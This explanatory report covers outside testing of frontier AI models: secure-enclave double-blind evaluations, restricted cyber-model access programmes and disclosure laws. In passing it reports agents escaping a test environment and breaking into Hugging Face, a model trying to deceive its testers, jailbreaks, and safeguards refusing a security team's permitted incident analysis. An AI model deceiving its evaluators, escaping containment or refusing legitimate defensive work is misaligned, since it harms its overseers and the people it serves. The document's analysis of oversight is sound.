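Restrictions on publication can leave the public with the least information about the models that most need scrutiny. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about that model. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an overseer will still see those results. OpenAI can fairly say that details of an unreleased model would help competitors, but a sentence saying that the model had tried to deceive its testers seems less likely to help them.

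Evaluators' financial ties to the company are another source of doubt. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, which is a sensible rule, but a consulting firm that owns no shares can still have a lot to lose from an unfavourable report. Transluce, by contrast, accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace.

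It is much less clear who could remove the evaluators than what they may see. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The published terms do not specify who can end the pilot early. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of whole companies, observed in January that developers could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. The embedded programmes have since changed some of these terms, but the developers still choose their evaluators.

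A company that dislikes its evaluators can let a short pilot expire, so it may not need to remove anyone. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the details of a broader assessment planned for early 2027 are not yet settled. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful. METR acknowledged in its August report on the Hugging Face attack that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stood by its conclusions.

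## Can a model be tested while both the model and the test stay secret?

An outside evaluator who works on a developer's servers never holds the weights, but the developer can read every question she asks. If those questions end up in the training data for the next model, a good score may only mean that the model has seen the test. She could keep her questions private by running the model on her own machines, but the developer won't give her a copy of the weights. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google's announcement of a possible solution, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say that high-stakes outside tests have required one side or the other to take the risk.

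Developers and evaluators both have good reasons not to share what they hold. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), a position paper, points out that a developer may want to keep a model's weights even from some of its own staff. Evaluators risk having their test questions leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. These leaks can be accidental, so a developer might promise in good faith not to keep the questions and still train on them. Some questions are also sensitive in themselves, for example if a government wrote them to test knowledge of biological weapons.

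### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove to outsiders which software it is running. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked secure enclaves fourth in importance among AI security priorities.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a pair of keys from these numbers. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so a valid signature shows that a message came from a genuine chip.

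Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops. A cloud company that owns the machine and inspects its memory should therefore see only scrambled data.

The chip also has to show what software is handling the data. As each layer of software loads, from the built-in firmware up to the testing program, the layer below computes the new layer's digital fingerprint. The chip signs the full set of fingerprints, and this signed report makes remote attestation possible.

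A fingerprint is of little use if nobody knows which program it belongs to, so the software's authors publish the source code and make the build reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. An evaluator can read the code, compile it and compare fingerprints, or rely on someone she trusts to do this. If the authors had substituted a different program, one honest outsider could expose them by publishing the mismatch.

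Before sending her questions, the evaluator gives the enclave a new random number to include in its report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. She then checks the report's signature, random number and fingerprints. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started, which lets her set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

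This works if both sides can read all the software, but the developer's code for running the model may be secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only basic operations from an agreed list. For example, a hidden line that multiplies two tables of numbers can't send the test questions to anyone, but it could still change the model's answers. The list therefore protects the test's secrecy better than it protects the result from tampering.

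### Google's double-blind evaluation

Google announced its pilot in August 2026. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model whose weights Google keeps private. It ran in Google's cloud on a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, alongside an Intel processor that encrypted the rest of the machine's memory. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, managed the uploads and approvals.

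Two organisations tested the model. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, used questions from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

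According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses to their own questions. The paper gives no scores, so the public learned that the procedure could work but not whether the model was safe. Faults are also harder to fix when Google can't see the responses. If the model gave bad advice about self-harm, AVERI would have to explain the fault well enough for Google to fix it without revealing the questions.

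Trask and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5 per cent for the extra computing, so a test that normally takes 100 hours should take less than 105. They don't report a measurement of their own.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a smaller pilot in 2024 in which OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The pilot used public material in place of real secrets.

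| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, an old open-weight model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private weights |
| Test | Five items from a public biology dataset | Private questions from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Cloud | Microsoft's | Google's |
| Model's architecture | Visible to the researcher | Some code closed to inspection |
| Published result | Time taken | No scores |

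The 2024 test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The later paper also identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, so faster chips would save very little time.

Most of the people who reported the 2026 pilot's success also built it. Of the paper's 30 authors, 15 list Google as an employer, and eight more list only OpenMined, which received early funding from Google. AVERI is more independent, though it has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The paper does disclose the pilot's main weaknesses, which makes it more useful than a simple announcement.

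### What both sides still have to trust

An enclave reduces the number of people the two sides must trust, but they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its certificates, the signed reports become worthless. The lowest layers of software are also closed, so outsiders can't inspect them and must rely on the manufacturer's claims.

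Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company would have to collude with the chip maker to break the protection. That is reassuring when the cloud company has no stake in the test, but in this pilot Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and supplied the service that signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to put a lot of trust in the company that the enclave was supposed to protect its questions from.

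Some of the protections described above were also missing. Google's code for running the model relied on private components, and replacing them would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't produce an identical file from it because the build uses private signing keys. There is no sign that Google read the questions, and cheating in its own demonstration would have been foolish. But the pilot's protections were weaker than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in the paper's abstract suggests.

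Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat an enclave. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) mentions published attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour or make two memory addresses lead to the same place. In other published attacks, researchers attached equipment between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the keys that enclaves use to sign their reports. With such a key, an attacker could produce a valid report for an unprotected machine. Manufacturers can fix some weaknesses with new firmware, and an evaluator can refuse machines running old versions, but chip makers often exclude physical attacks from their security claims.

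The two sides could reduce this danger by using a data centre that neither owns, as the 2024 pilot did. They could also run the test on chips from two manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal. Suppose each type of enclave has an independent 5 per cent chance of being broken. The chance that an attacker can break both, and so fake the result, is only 0.25 per cent, but the chance that at least one leaks the weights or questions is almost 10 per cent. A developer will probably prefer one good enclave, whereas a regulator who already has the questions under control might prefer two.

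### Large models, agents and white-box study

The biggest models don't fit on a single chip. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 H100s just to hold the weights. Every chip and every connection between chips then needs protection. The 2024 pilot paper warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model, and the 2026 paper names clusters of enclaves as the next step. Until such clusters work, enclaves are least useful for the largest models, which raise the most concern.

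A developer can compress the model to make it fit, but the evaluator is then testing a slightly different model. Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. It answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model, although a difference in how much text the two could handle at once explains part of the gap. Finding that a compressed model can't do something dangerous is therefore weaker evidence that the full model can't.

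Agents are harder to test in an enclave because they need tools. For a hacking test, an evaluator could simulate a small company network inside the enclave, but both sides would have to approve all of the network's software. If the evaluator connects the enclave to outside machines instead, the agent's messages could leak the evaluator's questions or the developer's secrets.

Sealing an agent in an enclave also prevents the developer from watching it. This is acceptable when the test is a list of questions, but much less so when it is a hacking test. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026, and a developer that can't read an agent's reasoning is less likely to stop it in time. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt automatically if a model altered its own weights or surroundings. The measurements they describe happen as software loads, so an automatic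 halt would require checks that continue after loading.

Tests of agents are hard to interpret even without these problems. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents. Running such a test in an enclave can keep it private but doesn't make the result more reliable.

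White-box study, which can find hidden behaviour that questioning the model misses, should be possible in an enclave. The evaluator's code could measure the model's internal activity and release only a summary. But each experiment in this kind of research depends on the last. If each took 28 minutes, as in the 2024 pilot, 40 experiments would take almost 19 hours, nearly all of it spent on approvals. The two sides could save time by approving a set of measurements in advance. Someone would still have to decide how much information each measurement may release, because an enclave releases whatever the approved software outputs, including details of the architecture.

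### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A developer could submit a well-behaved model for testing and sell a different one. In their account of the Google pilot, Trask and colleagues describe no way to confirm that the tested weights match the copy customers use, so AVERI apparently had to trust Google that they did.

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system to close this gap. An enclave runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, together with the fingerprints of the model, the testing code and the questions. Customers later send requests to another enclave, which compares the fingerprint of its weights with the logged one and does not run the model if they differ. Each customer gets a signed record that links the answer to the tested model, and can show it to a regulator if the answer suggests that the test missed something.

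The main drawback is that the developer has to run its public service in enclaves too. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon enclaves that had no AI chips, and it produced fewer than two tokens a second, against 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary AI chip. A hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from the missing AI chips. They expected a version with suitable chips to cost perhaps five times as much as normal, still far above Nvidia's 5 per cent. Someone needs to measure the cost of a complete test on a large model before a regulator relies on either figure.

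A matching fingerprint is strong evidence that two files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show how much they differ. Correcting one minor fault changes the fingerprint, and someone then has to decide whether the old test still applies. The fingerprint also has to cover the standing instructions and filters around the model, since changing them can make the same weights much safer or more dangerous.

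Developers can also improve a score by choosing which version to submit. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published the best. Suppose 27 versions would each answer 90 per cent of all possible questions correctly, and the developer tests each on 1,000. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 92 per cent by luck. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, but a log of every attempt would show readers that the published score was the best of 27.

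### Other routes

An evaluator may not need an enclave if only one of the two secrets has to be kept. For white-box work, she can use a software interface on the developer's servers, but the developer can then see her questions and methods. The paper on the 2024 pilot suggested combining the two approaches by adding NNsight, a tool for running experiments on a model's internals, to the enclave.

A supervised room at the developer's offices suits investigations better, because an evaluator there can read training records, watch an agent at work and question the staff, none of which an enclave allows. She might bring her test questions on a disk and watch an engineer wipe the machine afterwards, but she couldn't be sure that no other copy remained on it.

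Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights and later proves that the model with that fingerprint gave a certain answer, without revealing the weights. But the developer normally has to see the question to run the model and produce the proof, so this method keeps only the weights secret, while an enclave also protects the test. With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator encrypts her questions and the developer runs the model on them without decrypting them. Secure multi-party computation divides the work so that neither side sees the other's data, but they have to exchange a great many messages.

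Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers all of these methods currently impractical for large language models. He says homomorphic encryption is several orders of magnitude too slow. If a method made a model run 10,000 times slower, a one-hour test would take nearly 14 months. Cryptography may still be useful for small parts of a test, such as adding up scores that several evaluators want to keep private. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that OpenMined's software already uses several such techniques, as well as enclaves.

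| Route | Are the weights hidden from the evaluator? | Are the questions hidden from the developer? | How does she know which model ran? | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the outputs don't reveal them | Yes, if the chip and software are sound | Signed fingerprint | Fixed sets of private questions |
| Interface to the model's internals | Mostly | No | The developer's word | White-box experiments |
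| Supervised room | Mostly | Only if she trusts the machines | The developer's word and records | Agents and investigations |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Normally no | Mathematical proof | Small models for now |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Needs a separate proof | Small calculations for now |

Proving that a model gave certain answers doesn't prove that it will behave well. A developer might prove that its model refused all 1,000 dangerous requests in a secret test, but the proof wouldn't show how the model would respond to any other request. To rule out bad behaviour on every possible request, a developer would first need a mathematical definition of bad behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one for something as broad as harmful advice. Narrower guarantees about the software around a model are more realistic. Gekker and colleagues' specialists ranked work of this kind ninth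 in importance, and one of its aims is to prove that an AI system can't copy data out without permission.

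## Who may use a model that is held back from general release?

A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to people who defend computers and dangerous if attackers can use it. Its developer can choose a restricted release, which offers the model or some of its capabilities only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. A restricted release controls who may send requests to the model and which requests it will answer, whereas egress limits and locked racks protect the weights.

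### One model with two sets of safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, while only approved users can use Mythos. On a test of scientific research, Fable scores 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervene.

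A user first has to prove her identity to get past those safeguards. Anthropic asks individuals for a passport or similar document and sometimes a live selfie, and says the verification company Persona holds these on its behalf. OpenAI also requires individuals to own a physical security key, so that a thief with a stolen password can't use an approved account. The developer then watches for misuse. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days by default, and it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

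Monitoring is the best protection against an approved user who turns out to be a criminal, but the records it produces are also a security risk. A security team's questions to the model may describe vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed yet, so a month of them would be valuable to an attacker. Anthropic already exempts some customers from data retention and plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control.

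### Who chooses, and on what grounds

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that received access instead, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Its documentation, quoted by the software vendor WaveSpeedAI, described access as invitation-only, although open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme. Nobody else could apply, so those left out had no refusal to appeal.

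On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access.

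Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, which security professionals have been able to apply for since 6 October. Defense Access is open to individuals and covers work such as analysing malware. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and a decision takes two weeks or more. Specialized Access, the top tier, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every application for it with the US government, so even a French team that tests the French grid would go through this joint review. Existing Glasswing members are moving to this tier.

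Under the public criteria, a testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a single credential, such as recent credit for an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. A firm without one must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. Two excellent researchers who founded a company six months ago and have never published a flaw would not meet these criteria. This is hard on them, but criminals can also register a company quickly. The researchers could still apply for Defense Access.

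Anthropic tells applicants it refuses that they can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This helps someone who forgot a document much more than someone who thinks the company misjudged a good application. Anthropic does offer an appeal form to people whose accounts it has banned, and a help form to those who fail the identity check.

Individuals can join Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, but only organisations can apply to Red, the higher tier. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion gives the company a lot of discretion. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee entry. Some people who fail verification can try again. If they remain ineligible, support staff can't override the decision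 or give details of the checks.

Errors are hard to correct under such a rule. OpenAI admits that a technical fault led it to remove some people's Blue access and ask them to reapply. One of them reports on the company's user forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), that they had been approved for more than a month before the new check returned "ineligible". In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, another user, who claims Anthropic's programme accepted them immediately, got the reply that OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals. Outsiders can't verify either account, and when a company gives no reasons, even the applicant can't tell a justified refusal from a software bug.

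OpenAI also restricts a biology model, GPT-Rosalind, which it launched in April 2026 for qualified business customers in the United States. According to The Decoder, customers had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit access to approved users in secure environments. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to get it since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). University labs in the United States apply separately. OpenAI also selects some developers of defences against biological threats and sponsors their access.

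OpenAI has restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities instead of the whole model, which ordinary customers can use with standard safeguards. On 1 September a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that full access to those abilities would go to a small group responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. The group included the US government and companies that OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, but under its current guidance, reduced refusals on Astra are still available only through Red.

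| Programme | Who chooses | Main criteria | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Anthropic, mostly by invitation | Building or maintaining critical software or infrastructure | Mostly no application to refuse |
| Cyber Verification Program (since October 2026) | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Identity, evidence of security work, secure accounts | Reapply after seven days |
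| Daybreak | OpenAI | Identity, risk, intended use, value to cybersecurity | Sometimes another attempt; support can't override or explain |
| GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI | Beneficial research, controls against misuse | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities | OpenAI | Protecting critical infrastructure at first, now approval for Daybreak Red | Unclear for the first group, then as for Daybreak |

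In practice, the developer almost always decides who gets access. OpenAI's safety framework doesn't change this. The Next Web points out that the framework governs how a model's capabilities are rated, not who gets to use the model.

### What approved users have fixed

The best-documented benefit comes from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities its team had identified with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla counted and rated the flaws itself, putting 180 in its "high" category, 80 in "moderate" and 11 in "low".

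Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that attackers generally have to combine several flaws to take over someone's computer, because Firefox has layers of protection. A flaw rated "high" therefore may not be enough on its own. Mozilla also assumes that any flaw of this kind could be exploitable with enough effort, and doesn't usually build a working attack to check. That is prudent for a browser maker, but it makes the 180 an upper estimate of the practical danger.

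Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Restricted access doesn't explain the whole increase, because Mozilla had also built an automated system in which a model looks for a flaw and then writes a test to prove that it exists. This system had already found serious bugs with models that anyone could use. An earlier search with one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, but the method changed as well as the model, so the jump from 22 to 271 doesn't measure what Mythos added. Mozilla also says it has seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The gain is in speed and cost, and it is still very large for a team that could never have hired enough of those researchers.

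Figures for Glasswing as a whole are less informative. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 200 for each of the first 50 or so partners. Unlike Mozilla's 271, these flaws have not necessarily been fixed, and Anthropic also sells the model.

Anthropic made some of its claims checkable. After maintainers fixed flaws that the model had found in three pieces of software, Anthropic published descriptions of them. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, so that once it releases them, anyone can check that it had them when it published the fingerprint.

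### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Defenders without approval have to work with the standard safeguards, which hindered the response to a real attack in July 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its security team needed to analyse a large volume of logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the logs to leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as the models that had refused much of the work.

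Hugging Face says it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, so the refusals don't seem to have done lasting damage. It hasn't said how much time the failed attempts took. Because it used its own machines, neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the logs had to leave the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already containing the attack with open-source models when the two companies got in touch. A company without the staff or processors to run a large model itself would have been in a much worse position.

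The case supports vetting defenders in advance. Even a two-day decision is too slow for a company that discovers it needs approval while an intruder is inside its network. Approval might not have completely solved the problem either, since Anthropic warns approved users that its models may still refuse some permitted work. Hugging Face advises having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own machines before an incident, according to SC Media.

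Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were also facing high refusal rates from the leading models. On 10 August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less, for vetted users. A safeguard could perhaps identify an investigator from her account, employer and earlier work, but not from the malicious code alone, which looks the same whoever submits it.

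### The suspension of Fable 5

Governments can also decide who uses a model. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company received a letter signed by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, drawing on the company's statement, reports that he cited national security powers and told Anthropic to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

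The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality. An email address and a payment card don't show an account holder's citizenship, and a business customer would have had to check its employees' citizenship before any of them could log in again.

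The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* relays Anthropic's account that the government was concerned about reported ways to jailbreak the models' safeguards. If so, a ban on foreigners was a poor remedy, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. The ban makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign intelligence services, though a competent service could probably use an American account.

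On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). The order had lasted 18 days. After the government gave its approval, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The announcement gave no reason for the reversal, so customers couldn't tell from it whether Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards or officials had decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought.

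The government already had a gentler way to raise such concerns. An order of 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. Officials who find a problem in that period can ask for changes before any customer depends on the model. The period is close to the EU code's 20 business days for outside evaluations. But a full review that began on 2 June would have ended on 2 July, well after Fable 5's launch, so the arrangement had little chance of preventing this dispute.

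A developer may decline to give early access under the June order, whereas Anthropic could not refuse the letter. But the government has shown it can have a model withdrawn within hours, so developers may feel less free to decline than the word "voluntary" implies.

### Does restriction buy time, and for whom?

Developers defend restricted release mainly as a way to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) argues that trusted defenders should have advanced AI before attackers can use it on a large scale. This works only if attackers lack an equally good model in the meantime and defenders are able to use the time.

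The first condition may not hold for long. On one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off. Only those safeguards now prevent ordinary customers from using an ability that Anthropic had recently reserved for approved users. A reliable jailbreak would end the approved users' head start.

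Defenders may also have too few people to make use of a head start. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, which works out to about four fixes each that month if they fixed all 423 of April's bugs. At that rate, two volunteers maintaining a small open-source project would need about six months to fix 50 flaws, so a three-month head start would leave about half of them open. Money for repairs could therefore matter as much as access. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for using its models, partly for fixing flaws in widely used projects. The credits help volunteers write repairs faster but don't pay for the time they spend checking them.

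The main objection to restricted release is that it lets a few companies and governments choose who is protected. All eleven of Glasswing's named launch partners were American, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic can reply that flaws in the partners' products endanger people everywhere. Firefox users got 271 fixes without access to Mythos, and anyone who keeps a partner's software up to date benefits in the same way.

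That reply is strong for shared software but much weaker for software that only one organisation uses. A hospital in Portugal benefits when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows, but nobody at Microsoft will examine the booking system that the hospital's own staff wrote. For that, the hospital needs access itself or a contractor who has it, and Anthropic's rules require contractors to get separate approval to work for clients. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. If such a body also heard appeals from refused applicants, someone outside the companies would review their decisions.

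Supporters of open-weight models would remove the need for permission altogether. An open letter argued for open weights in July 2026, and two events that summer illustrated its case. Hugging Face could investigate the break-in because GLM-5.2 was already available to download. Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5, but no official could have switched off the copy of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's servers.

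One argument against open release is that developers cannot recall the weights. If an open-weight model turns out to be much better at attacking hospitals than its developer believed, the developer can publish a warning and a safer version, but criminals will keep the old one. A developer can withdraw a restricted model the same night, whether its reasons are good or bad.

The strength of this reply depends on the model. Hugging Face needed a model that was good enough and would read malicious code without refusing, not the most capable one. Releasing the weights of a model at that level may do little extra harm if attackers already have similar ones. The case for restriction is strongest for a model well ahead of anything attackers can download, and it weakens as open-weight models catch up.

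## What can regulators and the public still learn?

Regulators and the public often know little about a developer's models, defences and accidents, because most of what they hear comes from the developer. Several laws now require developers to publish or report some of this information, but they also allow information to stay secret on security grounds.

### How security becomes a reason to withhold

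The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, lets a developer redact the documents it has to publish where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a company could write that it had removed two paragraphs on how fast guards respond to alarms, and readers could then judge the omission. If the company thought that description too revealing, it could write less. The company itself decides what to redact and how much to explain, and SB 53 doesn't require it to send the full text to any official.

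Hardening also strengthens a company's claim that something is a trade secret. In American law, information generally qualifies if it is valuable because others don't know it and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Compartments and confidentiality agreements are such steps. A training method with its own codeword and list of authorised people is easier to defend as a trade secret than one that the whole company can discuss freely. So a company that tightens its security for good reasons also gets a better legal argument for not describing what it protects.

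Only a government can classify information, and normally only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer can't classify its own risk report. But Thiergart and colleagues suggest that companies may need classified contracts with the government to vet their staff well enough to reach SL5, and those contracts would bring government secrecy rules into the company. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a clause in such a contract could override part of the state's disclosure law.

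Delaying disclosure is the mildest form of withholding information. A delay of a few days is easy to justify while engineers are still fixing a flaw, and each law sets its own limit on how long disclosure can be delayed.

### What the laws require

Most of SB 53's duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 100 trillion trillion calculations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

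New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final amendment on 27 March. The text that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January repeats whole paragraphs of SB 53, with a few important changes. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" each one. California lets the developer set a reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, but in New York the state must agree to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the final law kept California's grounds for redaction.

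Illinois was the third state to adopt this template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of developers, a duty that begins in 2028. The audits must take place every year, and the act sets rules for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

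The computing threshold for the strictest rules in the EU's AI Act is a tenth of California's. A developer that signs the Code of Practice must give the Commission's AI Office its full framework and a report on each model, unredacted unless a national security law requires otherwise. It only has to give the public summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the developer's defences.

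| Law | What the public gets | What officials also get | What the public version may omit | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed | Full frameworks and model reports, and answers to formal requests | Details that would weaken defences, commercial secrets | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | The framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of risks from internal use | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | 15 days |
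| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, in more detail | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, plus audit results under rules of their own | Incident reports | Follows California's template | 72 hours |

The Illinois deadline comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments. All three states require incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury to be reported within 24 hours.

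According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the main difference between the two approaches is that developers supply their frameworks to the AI Office under the European code, while California makes them publish theirs. The European approach suits security details better, because officials can read an unredacted account of a company's defences without making it available to spies. But the public has to trust that the officials read and understood it.

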